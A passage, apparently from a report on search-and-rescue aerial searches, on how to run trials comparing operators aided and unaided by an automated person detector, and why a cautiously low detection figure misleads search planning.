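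The comparison counts only encounters in which the aided or the unaided operators find the person, but not both. If only the aided operators find the person in 30% of encounters, and only the unaided ones do in 10%, a trial of 50 independent encounters would show the benefit about six times in ten. A trial of 100, less than a fifth of 531, would show it about nine times in ten. With one person every 20 minutes, however, 100 encounters take 33 hours to watch, and each hour needs two operators. Showing people more often would save time but make the unaided operators look better than they should, because they would know that another target was coming soon.

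A service can start collecting evidence immediately by running the detector on recordings of its real searches, without showing the results to the crew. This takes some computing time and measures the number of false alerts per hour in real weather. It measures misses poorly, because the service knows the positions only of people who were found, and they were probably easier to see.

A successful comparison would justify using the detector as a prompt, and possibly as a filter if operators who saw only its selections did as well as those who watched everything. It would not justify using the detector for a search record, because the planner needs to know how many people the search misses, not just whether it misses fewer than before. Entering a cautiously low figure does not solve this. In the example with four areas, suppose the flight had a 90% chance of finding a person in the first area,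 but the planner enters 50% to be safe. The planner will then send the next two flights over that area again, although there is only a 19% chance that the person is there rather than in one of the other three.
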